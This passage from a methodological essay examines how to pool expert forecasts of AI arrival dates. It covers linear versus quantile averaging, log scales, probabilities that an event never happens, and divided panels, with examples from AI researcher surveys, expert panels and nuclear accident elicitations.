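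Whether the concentration is desirable depends on whether the minority knows something the others don't or has misunderstood the question. Adamczewski chose the median because it conveniently gives the same curve in both directions, but he considers the mean a reasonable option and rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

### One question or two

Merging tasks and occupations is a decision about what to forecast. Adamczewski argues that the two questions describe nearly the same event, so the difference in the answers is largely an effect of wording, like the difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. Analysts already merge those two formats without much comment. He also thinks readers will remember a single number whatever the authors do. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six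 of these gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, likewise lists the tasks date, 2047, as a key finding and mentions full automation when it discusses the limitations of surveys.

The objection to merging is that the result isn't anyone's forecast of a defined event. If respondents understood the two questions differently, 2073 is a compromise between the dates of two milestones. The equal weights are also a choice, since 1,714 people answered about tasks and only 774 about occupations. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Publishing both dates alongside the merged one would answer most of the objection, and he supports making the separate results available.

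He is more confident about showing how much the respondents differ, a change that requires no pooling rule. The original graphs showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, so it shrinks as the sample grows, even if opinions stay as far apart. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their graph, where the interval is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. An interval containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

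Part of that range comes from the question's wording, which changes the answers substantially, rather than from disagreement among respondents. Two respondents with the same beliefs could give very different forecasts because one answered about tasks with fixed probabilities and the other about occupations with fixed years. Pooling the answers counts this difference as uncertainty about the date, which is defensible if nobody knows which question elicits the better forecast.

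### Comparing surveys

Other surveys of AI researchers have pooled their answers differently, which makes their headline years hard to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, drew some of its curves by a "median parameters" method. As the name implies, this method takes the median of each fitted parameter across respondents and draws one curve with those values. The result can differ from both the mean and the median of the respondents' CDFs. Suppose three respondents have gamma curves with shapes of 1, 4 and 9 and scales of 20, 10 and 2 years. Their medians are about 14, 37 and 17 years. The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 10, so the pooled curve is the same as the second respondent's, which has the latest median of the three.

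AI Impacts' own series is more consistent, at least up to 2023. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 respondents and gives a 50% date of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

| Survey | 50% date, tasks | 50% date, occupations | Gap in years |
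|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio does not describe how AI Impacts fitted or pooled the new answers. This affects how to interpret the last row, because the method may have changed. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future surveys, and the code allows either the old method or his. If the method stayed the same, the five-year shift for tasks reflects a change in the answers. If it changed, his earlier comparison suggests that the 50% dates would still be roughly comparable, as long as the two questions stayed separate. The 20% and 80% dates would not be comparable, because the mean and the median differ most there.

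The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so 2042 summarizes what researchers thought at the end of 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. Changing the curve or pooling rule can't correct for this.

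## Averaging years, logarithms of years or compute

AI Impacts averaged its respondents' probabilities at each date, so it made no difference whether it measured time in years or on some other scale. The scale does matter to an analyst who averages dates. Suppose one forecaster's median is 10 years from now and another's is 90. There are at least three ways to average them:

- Averaging the years gives (10 + 90)/2 = 50 years, the arithmetic mean.
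- Averaging the logarithms of the years and converting back gives √(10 × 90) = 30 years, the geometric mean.
- Averaging yearly rates, 1/10 and 1/90, and converting back gives 2/(1/10 + 1/90) = 18 years, the harmonic mean.

### Which rules depend on the scale

Let h be any strictly increasing function that relabels the time axis, such as the logarithm of years from now, and write t = h(x) for the new label of date x. The event has happened by x exactly when it has happened by t, so each forecaster's CDF on the new axis is Gᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(x). The linear pool on the new axis is therefore

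Σ wᵢGᵢ(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x) = F(x)

which is the linear pool on the old one. The same argument covers every rule that uses only the forecasters' probabilities at a date to find the pooled probability at that date, including the log-odds average of CDFs and the beta-transformed pool.

Epoch AI averages the probabilities from different models linearly, because each model starts from different assumptions and a model's weight can represent how much credence its assumptions deserve. For people's all-things-considered judgments, it averages log odds, which it regards as forecasting best practice. These reasons concern the scale for probability, and neither rule requires choosing a scale for time.

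Horizontal rules start from the forecasters' dates at one probability level, x₁ to xₙ. Changing the scale with an increasing function h turns these into h(x₁) to h(xₙ) and keeps them in order, so the median date is unaffected if the number of forecasters is odd. With an even number, the horizontal median averages the two middle dates, so it depends on the scale.

A change of scale h leaves the quantile average unaffected only if Σ wᵢh(xᵢ) equals h(Σ wᵢxᵢ). This is true for all dates only if the graph of h is a straight line, as when an analyst switches from years to months. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so averaging on a log scale gives an earlier date whenever the forecasters disagree.

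The logarithmic pool works with densities, which do change when the axis is relabelled, because the same probability now covers a longer or shorter stretch. If h′(x) is the slope of h, the new density is gᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x)/h′(x). Before rescaling to a total of 1, the pool is

Π gᵢ(t)^wᵢ = Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ / h′(x)^(Σwᵢ) = Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ / h′(x)

Changing the axis from x to h(x) multiplies every density by 1/h′(x). If the weights sum to 1, the weighted geometric mean of the densities gains the same factor, so the pooled distribution is the same on both axes. Multiplying two forecasts' densities together introduces the factor twice, so the result depends on the scale unless the analyst also divides by a density that represents the forecasts' shared information.

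The choice of scale also affects some scores but not others. On a scale of years, a ten-year miss adds as much to the CRPS when the event is 100 years away as when it is 20 years away. On a log scale, the same miss adds much less for the more distant event. Changing the scale shifts every forecast's logarithmic score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

The scale also determines which shapes the quantile average preserves. Lognormal forecasts are normal on a log scale, so averaging their quantiles in log years gives another lognormal distribution. Averaging the quantiles in years generally does so only if the forecasts have the same spread on the log scale.

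A log scale also needs a starting date, and the choice affects the average. Counting from the start of 2027, A's median is 5 years away and B's is 18. Their geometric mean is 9.5 years, or 2036.5, compared with 2038.5 for the arithmetic mean and 2034.8 for the harmonic mean. The geometric mean would be 2037.3 counting from the start of 2020 and 2035.5 counting from the start of 2030. An analyst who always counts from the present will report a changing date even if A and B never change their medians. A's normal distribution also puts about 5% of its probability before 2027. Counting from 2027, those dates are a negative number of years away and have no logarithm.

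### What would justify each average

To compare whole distributions, suppose the forecasters with medians of 10 and 90 years each expect a constant rate of arrival until the event happens. A forecaster with median m then has the CDF F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), and every quantile is proportional to m. All three averages preserve this shape.

| Equal weights | 10% quantile (years) | Median (years) | 90% quantile (years) | Mean (years) | Arrival within 10 years |
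|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of years | 7.6 | 50 | 166 | 72 | 13% |
| Average of log years | 4.6 | 30 | 100 | 43 | 21% |
| Average of rates | 2.7 | 18 | 60 | 26 | 32% |
| Linear pool, on any scale | 2.8 | 25 | 209 | 72 | 29% |

Averaging log years makes sense if forecasters make multiplicative errors. If one forecaster says 10 years and another says 90, averaging log years gives 30 and averaging years gives 50. If 30 is the best estimate, each forecaster is off by a factor of three. If 50 is, each is off by 40 years. Errors of that size are hard to imagine for events that are close, because underestimating a 10-year wait by 40 years would put the event 30 years in the past. An analyst with a record of past forecasts could check whether the typical error grows in proportion to the waiting time, which would favour the log scale.

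Averaging rates suits forecasters who think the event could happen in any year but disagree about how likely it is each year. With constant rates, it gives the same distribution as the logarithmic pool, because multiplying the exponential densities averages their rates. The forecaster with the higher rate therefore keeps the same influence however long the event fails to happen. The linear pool starts with the same rate, 3.9% per year, but falls to 1.9% after 25 years without the event. The two rules hardly differ over the next few years, as their 10% quantiles show.

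If the rates change over time, an analyst can average them at each date. The pooled chance of no arrival by any given date is then the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' chances of no arrival by that date. This is a vertical rule, so it doesn't depend on the scale or the starting date. For A and B it gives a median of 2034.0.

Averaging years is appropriate when the cost of a decision is proportional to time. Someone who must fund a monitoring programme at a fixed cost per year until the event happens needs to know the mean waiting time. The forecasters' means are 14 and 130 years, which average to 72. Averaging log years would lower this to 43 and leave the programme short of money if 72 is right. But the linear pool also has a mean of 72, so a linear cost is no reason to prefer the quantile average over the linear pool.

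### Rates of rare accidents

Nuclear engineers have debated this choice for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), a panel of 12 experts estimated how often reactors would lose coolant through breaks of various sizes. The analysts calculated a mean, a median, and 5% and 95% quantiles for each expert's yearly frequency, then took the geometric mean of each figure across the panel. Taking the geometric mean of the quantiles is quantile averaging on a log scale.

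The method of combining the experts' estimates affected the group estimates more than anything else the analysts varied, including the shape of the distributions and the correction for overconfidence. The geometric means were close to the medians of the experts' estimates and broadly consistent with operating experience. Arithmetic means and the linear pool gave significantly higher means and 95% quantiles.

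Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, defended the geometric mean with an example. Five experts put the frequency of an accident at about 1 per million years, and a sixth puts it at 100 per million years. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 per million years and the geometric mean is 2.25. Brothers argued that one outlier should not dominate a group estimate, especially when the experts may not be equally expert. He added that the lower figure would avoid needless costs if the outlier were wrong. However, if each expert has a one-in-six chance of being right, the expected frequency is 17.5 per million years.

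The outlier's influence depends on whether people estimate frequencies or waiting times. If the same six people gave waiting times, the sixth would say 10,000 years and the others about a million. The arithmetic mean would be about 800,000 years, so the outlier would have little effect. Averaging frequencies gives the most influence to whoever expects the event soonest, while averaging waiting times gives the most to whoever expects it latest. Of the three averages, only the geometric mean gives the same answer either way, 2.25 per million years or, equivalently, once in 444,000 years.

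The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005) that the geometric average was less conservative than the linear pool, which two earlier reports had described. It suggested that regulators could choose a pipe-break size large enough to cover the results of every method, or justify a smaller one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final report did not recommend a single set of frequencies for all uses. A later Commission analysis, which includes operating data up to mid-2024, still starts from the geometric mean of the panel's results.

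### Very large answers

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, averaging years failed completely. Adamczewski gives the means and medians of the fixed-probability answers.

| Years until | Every task: mean | Every task: median | Every occupation: mean | Every occupation: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| A 50% chance | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| A 90% chance | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

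For a 90% chance of machines doing every task, the 85th percentile of the answers was only 100 years, so the mean of 457,000 years describes almost nobody's view. About half of the 1,714 people who were asked about tasks answered in this format, so their answers must add up to roughly 390 million years. A single answer of a few hundred million years could account for nearly all of that. Adamczewski argues that the largest answers inevitably dominate the mean because waiting times can't go below zero but have no upper limit.

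Weighting the respondents by past performance might not solve the problem. In Cooke's expert studies, the averaged medians still had a mean error of 279 times the true value with performance weights, down from 1,472 times without them.

Averaging the logarithms of years greatly reduces the effect of one enormous answer. If about 860 people answered and all but one said 50 years, a single answer of 390 million would raise the geometric mean to only about 51. The method works less well when many respondents use a huge number to mean "never". An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), interpreted forecasts of more than 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of its 164 respondents gave at least one. If 15 of 164 people typed one million years and the rest said 50, the geometric mean would be about 120 years. If the 15 typed one billion instead, it would be about 230, even though they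 still meant "never".

Adamczewski rejected the geometric mean of years because he expected numerical and conceptual problems like those he had with log odds. The median was the only method of combining years that he managed to apply. The median stays the same whether the 15 people type a million or a billion.

### Compute requirements

Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and work out the date from that. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model bases its estimates on comparisons with brains and evolution. They range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, according to Epoch AI's summary.

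Suppose two forecasters' medians are 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ operations. The arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10³⁵, and it would be almost the same if the first forecaster had said 10²⁰. On a log scale, the average is 10³³. The log scale is more natural here because such estimates usually multiply several uncertain quantities whose errors also multiply, such as the size of a model and the computation per training step.

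Averaging log requirements can also be equivalent to averaging arrival dates. Suppose the largest affordable training run is C₀ operations today and grows steadily by g powers of ten per year. After t years it is C₀ × 10^(gt), which reaches a requirement K when

t = (log₁₀ K − log₁₀ C₀)/g

The date is a straight-line function of log K, so the average of the dates is the date for the average of the log requirements:

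Σ wᵢtᵢ = (Σ wᵢ log₁₀ Kᵢ − log₁₀ C₀)/g

This is true at every probability level, so the two quantile averages give the same distribution of dates, provided all the forecasters share the same C₀ and g.

If growth slows down or speeds up, the relationship is no longer a straight line. Suppose C₀ is 10²⁷ and available compute grows tenfold every two years for ten years, reaching 10³². After that, it either continues at the same pace, slows to tenfold every five years, or speeds up to tenfold every year.

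| Growth after ten years | Years until 10³⁰ | Years until 10³⁶ | Average of the two dates | Years until 10³³ | Years until 5 × 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 17.4 |
| Slower | 6 | 30 | 18 | 15 | 28.5 |
| Faster | 6 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 13.7 |

When growth slows, each additional power of ten takes longer, so averaging the dates gives a later result than averaging the log requirements. The opposite happens when growth speeds up. A slowdown is plausible because part of the growth comes from greater willingness to spend, and spending on one training run can't grow faster than the economy forever. In the extreme case where available compute stops growing at 10³⁵, the second forecaster's requirement is never met, so the average date is infinite. Averaging the log requirements still gives 10³³, which can be met.

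Cotra's model combines its distributions of compute requirements in a weighted average and then converts the result into dates. Because this is a linear pool, converting each distribution first and then combining the resulting date distributions would give the same answer, as long as every conversion used the same projection of available compute.

For the quantile average, whether to average before or after converting compute requirements to dates depends on what the forecasters disagree about. If they share a projection of available compute and differ only in their estimates of the requirement, averaging the log requirements first lets errors in those estimates cancel on the scale where they arise. If they also disagree about how fast compute will grow, each forecaster's requirement has to be converted with that forecaster's own projection, so only the dates can be averaged.

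## Probability that the event comes late or never

If available compute stops growing before it reaches a forecaster's requirement, part of that forecaster's probability has no date. The same is true for anyone who thinks that a ban, a catastrophe or a technical obstacle might prevent the event altogether. Their CDF rises and then levels off below 1. Write q for the never-probability and C for the CDF of the date on the condition that the event happens. The full CDF is

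F(x) = (1 − q) C(x)

Suppose the normal curves of A and B now describe the date conditional on the capability arriving, and A gives a 10% chance that it never does. A's CDF then levels off at 90%. It reaches 50% where A's conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, so A's median moves from 2032.0 to 2032.4. If B gives a 40% chance that the capability never arrives, B's median moves from 2045.0 to 2049.8, where B's conditional curve reaches 83.3%. B's CDF stays below 60%, so analysts treat B's quantiles at 60% and above as infinite.

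Neither forecaster now has a finite mean date, because even a 0.1% chance that the event never happens makes the mean infinite. The median is still finite if the probability of never is below 50%. The CRPS penalty can also be infinite. If the capability does arrive, A's CDF stays at least 10 points below 1 at every later date, and the squared gap adds up to infinity over all those dates. Scoring such forecasts with the CRPS therefore requires a cutoff date.

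### Never, later or not stated

When a forecast gives an event only a 65% chance of happening by the last year in the questionnaire, the remaining 35% is called the horizon mass. The forecaster may assign it to the event happening later or to the event never happening, or may not specify which.

A survey can separate "later" from "never" by asking both whether the event will ever happen and whether it will happen by a given date. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The mean answers were 86.4% that such systems are possible in principle, 70.7% that someone will ever create one, and 62.6% that this will happen by 2100. If the same people answered each question, subtracting the means gives 8.1% that the first such system is created after 2100, 15.7% that such systems are possible but never created,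 and 13.6% that they are impossible.

| Outcome | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Created by 2100 | 62.6% |
| Created after 2100 | 8.1% |
| Possible, but never created | 15.7% |
| Impossible in principle | 13.6% |

A survey that stopped at 2100 would have left 37.4% unexplained, and in this case more than three quarters of it means "never".

Whether an analyst can combine probabilities of "never" also depends on which reasons for "never" each survey allows. Caviola and Saad's participants most often mentioned an earlier catastrophe as a barrier. Others mentioned regulation, a technological setback or a deliberate decision not to create such systems. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes many of the catastrophes. Never-probabilities from the two surveys would therefore not be comparable even if both had asked about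 the same technology.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents could tick a box marked "never" instead of naming a year. Each tick sets a lower limit on that person's never-probability:

- 28 of the 170 respondents (16.5%) ticked it for a 90% chance, so their never-probability was at least 10%.
- Seven ticked it for a 50% chance, which implies at least 50%.
- Two ticked it for a 10% chance, which implies at least 90%.

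Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the published date of 2075 for a 90% chance is the median for the 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 answers as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers.

They also reproduce two older polls. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". A questionnaire without a "never" option would have put these two groups together. The other poll, of 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, had five answer categories, ending with "more than 50 years". The published percentages sum to 62%. If they are shares of respondents, it is unclear whether the rest meant "never" or gave no answer.

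### What each rule does with never-probabilities

Suppose three equally weighted forecasters give never-probabilities of 5%, 10% and 40%, so their CDFs level off at 95%, 90% and 60%.

| Rule | Pooled never-probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 18.3% |
| Log-odds average of CDFs | 13.6% |
| Median | 10% |
| Quantile average | 40% |
| Logarithmic pool | 13.6% or more |

The three distributions give probabilities of 95%, 90% and 60% that the event ever happens. The linear pool levels off at their average, 81.7%, and the median levels off at 90%. The log-odds average uses the geometric mean of the odds 19, 9 and 1.5, which is 6.35. This corresponds to a probability of 86.4% and leaves 13.6% for "never".

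The quantile average behaves differently because it averages dates. All three forecasters have a date for each probability below 60%, but from 60% upwards the third forecaster's date is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. The pooled CDF therefore levels off at 60%, however much higher the other two forecasters go and whatever weight the third has, as long as it isn't zero. If 99 forecasters were certain of the event and one gave it a 40% chance, the quantile average would give it a 40% chance and have no median. The usual argument for quantile averaging is that random errors shift everyone's curve earlier or later, but such a shift can't turn a date into "never".

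With the logarithmic pool, the pooled probability of "never" also depends on the forecasters' distributions over dates. "Never" counts as one more outcome, and its pooled probability before rescaling is the geometric mean of the forecasters' never-probabilities. The pooled density over dates shrinks where the forecasters disagree, so rescaling shifts probability to "never". If A and B each gave "never" 10%, their logarithmic pool would give it 29%, solely because their date distributions overlap so little. This is hard to defend, since both forecasters are 90% sure that the capability will arrive.

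### Pooling the never-probability first

One remedy is to pool forecasts of whether the event happens separately from forecasts of when. The analyst pools the probabilities that the event never happens, pools the date distributions conditional on the event happening, and multiplies the pooled conditional CDF by the pooled probability that it happens. A single infinite quantile then cannot determine the result, and disagreement about dates cannot raise the pooled probability that the event never happens.

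The second step needs weights, and equal weights don't reproduce the linear pool. With never-probabilities of 10% for A and 40% for B, the linear pool is

F(x) = ½ [0.9 C_A(x) + 0.6 C_B(x)] = 0.45 C_A(x) + 0.30 C_B(x)

It levels off at 75%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the distribution of the date on the condition that the capability arrives:

0.6 C_A(x) + 0.4 C_B(x)

A has 60% of the weight because A gave arrival a higher probability. In general, forecaster i's weight in the conditional distribution is proportional to wᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

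| A's never-probability 10%, B's 40% | Never | Median if it arrives | Overall median | Arrival before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 2034.7 | 2040.3 | 39% |
| Average never-probability, then linear pool of conditional dates | 25% | 2036.9 | 2042.8 | 32% |
| Average never-probability, then quantile average of conditional dates | 25% | 2038.5 | 2040.2 | 14% |
| Quantile average of the full distributions | 40% | 2037.9 | 2041.1 | 13% |

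The first two rows differ by more than two years in both medians, although they use the same curves and the same 25%. As in the earlier example of no arrival by 2032, the cause is that updating the linear pool shifts its weights. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that pooling before or after updating gives the same result if the experts agree on the probability of each outcome that the condition rules out. Here the condition rules out only "never", so the first two rows would match if A and B gave it the same probability.

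The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, so its median on the condition of arrival is 2035.4 in either order.

Equal weights are still reasonable if the reasons for doubting the event have little to do with its timing. Suppose B's 40% reflects a fear that governments will ban the technology, while B's dates come from knowledge of the engineering. If the technology arrived, that would show B had misjudged the politics, but it would be no reason to trust B's engineering less. However, equal weights also give someone who is 99% sure the event will never happen as much influence on the conditional date as someone who is sure it will. The doubter may not have thought much about the date, since they consider the event so unlikely.

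### Caps, stated years and fitted tails

A cap replaces every date after some horizon, and "never", with the horizon. This makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. The mean for A and B is 2052.9 with a cap of 2100 and 2077.9 with a cap of 2200. Each year added to the cap raises the mean by a quarter of a year because the pooled probability of "never" is 25%. The linear pool's median is 2040.3 with either cap.

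A cap does more harm to the quantile average. At a probability of 70%, A's date is 2034.3 and B's is infinite. With a cap of 2100, the average becomes 2067, a year to which neither forecaster gives any noticeable probability. The cap also lowers the pooled never-probability from B's 40% to A's 10%, because the pooled date reaches the cap only where both forecasters' dates do, which is above 90%.

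Reporting only the probability that the event happens by certain years avoids dividing up the probability that lies beyond the last of them. Hadshar gives such figures from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran with experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The remaining quarter, which covers both after 2100 and never, can stay undivided. Readers who want a median date have to interpolate, however, and a straight line between the last two points puts it around 2077.

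Forecasters in the tournament also directly estimated when an advanced AI system that passes four tests would arrive. The median superforecaster answered 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which leaves only a 5% chance that the system arrives later or never. Much of the contrast with the 25% left over after 2100 may be due to the two questions' different milestones. Some forecasters may also have treated the event as certain because the question asked when it would happen.

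The last remedy is to extrapolate the distribution past the last date the forecast covers. Epoch AI did this for models whose medians its review could give only as "after 2100". Its linear average of five models reaches 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089, and reaches 90% in 3022. The 90% date depends almost entirely on the fitted gamma curves, which assume that the event eventually happens. If 15 of the 46 percentage points remaining after 2100 meant "never", the average would not reach 90% on any date, but its median would still be 2089 because that falls before 2100. Epoch AI warns that its extrapolation has an important subjective component and will misrepresent some of the forecasters' beliefs.

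It is usually best to report the linear pool's probability that the event happens by each stated year, and separately the probability that it never happens, if the survey asked for one. A median is safe to add if the pool reaches 50% before the last year in the questions. A mean date is worth reporting only if the decision has a time horizon, such as a budget that ends in 2060.

### The 2026 panel and the year 2050

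The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year in which this will happen, if it does. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

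The median expert gave an 80% probability that the event would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person had given all these answers, multiplying the last three probabilities by 0.8 would give their unconditional forecast.

| | If it happens before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
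| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person would think it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by 2050. Their unconditional median is the date at which the conditional CDF reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100, no arrival at all, and a future in which such systems exist but most panelists don't agree that they do.

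"Experts say 2050" leaves out the condition that the event arrives before 2100. The institute's own heading for the result leaves it out too, although the text below the heading includes it. The omission distorts comparisons. AI Impacts' date of 2047 for machines doing every task doesn't have this condition, so the comparable year for the panel is about 2057. The two surveys then differ by about ten years instead of three, though their definitions differ as well.

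Even 40% by 2050 is only what a single forecaster who gave both median answers would say. The 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions and may come from different people. Two panels of three people could each have a median of 80% for arrival before 2100 and a median of 50% for arrival by 2050 if the event happens.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Chance by 2050 |
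|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Second panel | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

The median chance by 2050 is 25% in the first panel and 47.5% in the second, even though the published medians would be identical. Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the two answers. If the people most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, the linear pool's chance by 2050 is higher than the product of the averages.

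The institute can avoid the problem because it has each panelist's answers. It could multiply each panelist's answers together and publish the median or mean chance of AGI by 2050. Its usual method for pooling dates would not do this. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute fits a beta or gamma distribution to each person's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, then mixes the distributions using weights that correct for who answered the survey. If it applied those weights to the conditional dates alone, a panelist who considers AGI unlikely before 2100 would have as much influence as an equally weighted one who considers it nearly certain. Multiplying each weight by that person's probability of AGI before 2100 would make the result match the linear pool.

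## Forecasters split into an early and a late camp

A panel's median year may be one that few of its members expect. The 2026 panel's median of 2050 could come from experts who mostly answered around 2050, or from one group expecting AGI in the 2030s and another expecting it in the 2070s. A and B are a small example of such a split. Their linear pool has a peak near each forecast, while their quantile average has a single peak between them.

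### Two peaks or one

The case for two peaks is that the camps disagree about how the world works, and one of them is roughly right. If A expects existing methods to suffice and B expects a further discovery to be necessary, a reader who doesn't know which is right should give most of the probability to two separate periods, around 2032 and around 2045. *Optimal Prior Pooling from Expert Opinions* (2022) treats the ability to produce two peaks as a strength of its pooling method. In one of its examples, the combined density has two peaks and so can represent an expert whose curve lies far to the right of the others.

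The argument for giving the combined distribution one peak is that the camps disagree for reasons that have little to do with the event being forecast. People in the early camp may work for companies that benefit from optimism, and people in the late camp may have learned to distrust hype. If one camp's dates are too early and the other's are too late, the true date most likely falls between them, and the linear pool gives those years too little probability.

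The case for averaging quantiles is weaker when forecasters differ because of bias than when they differ because of independent noise. If everyone in a camp shares the same bias, three members amount to one reading, and adding a fourth does not reduce the bias. An analyst who believes this should give the camps equal weight whatever their size. An analyst who knows roughly how large a camp's bias is should shift that camp's distribution to correct for it before pooling.

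### One forecaster changes sides

Suppose three of five equally weighted forecasters have A's distribution and two have B's. Then one of the three switches to B's. The pooled medians are as follows.

| Rule | Three like A, two like B | Two like A, three like B | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2032.0 | 2045.0 | 13.0 |
| Linear pool | 2034.7 | 2040.2 | 5.5 |
| Quantile average | 2037.2 | 2039.8 | 2.6 |

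The logarithmic pool and the log-odds average each move by about two years.

The median rule takes the third-highest of the five probabilities at each date, which always belongs to the majority camp. The pooled curve is therefore identical to A's before the switch and to B's after it. A larger panel doesn't help if it is almost evenly split. With 51 forecasters like A and 50 like B, one forecaster switching camps still moves the median date by 13 years under the median rule, but by only about four months under the linear pool. The jump is largest when the camps are most distinct, and forecasters with views in between would make it smaller.

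With the linear pool, the switch replaces one fifth of the mixture. It lowers the pooled probability at each date by a fifth of the gap between A's and B's curves, which is never more than 20 percentage points. At 2040.2, for example, the probability falls from 67% to 50%. The median moves much further than this suggests because it lies at the edge of the dip between the peaks. For a small change in the pool,

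change in median ≈ fall in F at the median / density at the median

so the same fall moves the median further where the density is low. Between 2034.7 and 2040.2, the original pool accumulates only about 3% per year. Near its early peak it accumulates 8% per year, and making up a loss of 17 points at that rate would take only about two years.

The instability gets worse as the camps move apart. If B's mean were 2075, the switch would move the linear pool's median from 2034.9 to 2070.2, but the pool's probability of arrival by any date would still change by at most 20 points. In the original example, the chance of arrival by the middle of 2038 falls from 63% to 45%, which is a reasonable response when one forecaster in five changes their mind. The linear pool's median is therefore a poor headline number for a divided panel, even when the pool is a good forecast.

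The quantile average is steadier because its median is the average of the forecasters' medians, so one switch moves it by only 2.6 years, a fifth of 13. But its peak is where neither camp has one. Before the switch, it gives 40% to the four years centred on 2037.2, while A gives them 13% and B gives them 10%. The method pairs A's most likely dates with B's and averages each pair, which produces dates in the gap between the camps.

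### The cost of choosing wrongly

If an analyst issues one distribution and outcomes follow another, the average CRPS rises by the squared gap between the two CDFs, added up over all dates. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change this increase, so the two possible mistakes are equally bad. For three forecasters like A and two like B, the increase is about 0.6 years.

| | Linear pool's average CRPS | Quantile average's average CRPS |
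|---|---|---|
| Outcomes follow the linear pool | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Outcomes follow the quantile average | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The logarithmic score favors the linear pool more. The linear pool's density is never less than about a fifth of the quantile average's, which limits how far its score can fall below the quantile average's. At 2050, however, the quantile average's density is only about one fiftieth of the linear pool's, even though B gives a 16% chance of arrival after that date. The linear pool is therefore the better choice for someone who can't tell whether the forecasts differ because of rival accounts or noise, and who fears giving too little probability to an outcome that a whole camp expected.

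### The clusters in the 2023 survey

The clearest sign of camps among AI researchers comes from the 2023 survey's questions about automating all occupations. Adamczewski plotted histograms of the respondents' fitted CDF values at particular years. A large majority gave very low probabilities of full automation by 2040 and by 2060, while a minority gave much higher ones. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed one big cluster near 0 and another near 1, and he describes opinion as extremely polarised. The answers about tasks were also skewed, but less so, and showed no strong split at any year.

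Respondents' probabilities for a given year can form two clusters even when their median dates form only one. Suppose the median dates form a bell curve centred on 2090 with a standard deviation of 30 years, and each respondent's own distribution has a standard deviation of 10 years. About a third of respondents would then give less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2090, another third would give more than 90%, and only 7% would give between 40% and 60%. The histogram of these probabilities would look polarised without there being two camps, because the respondents disagree by much more than their own distributions allow for. A histogram of their median dates would show whether there are two camps.

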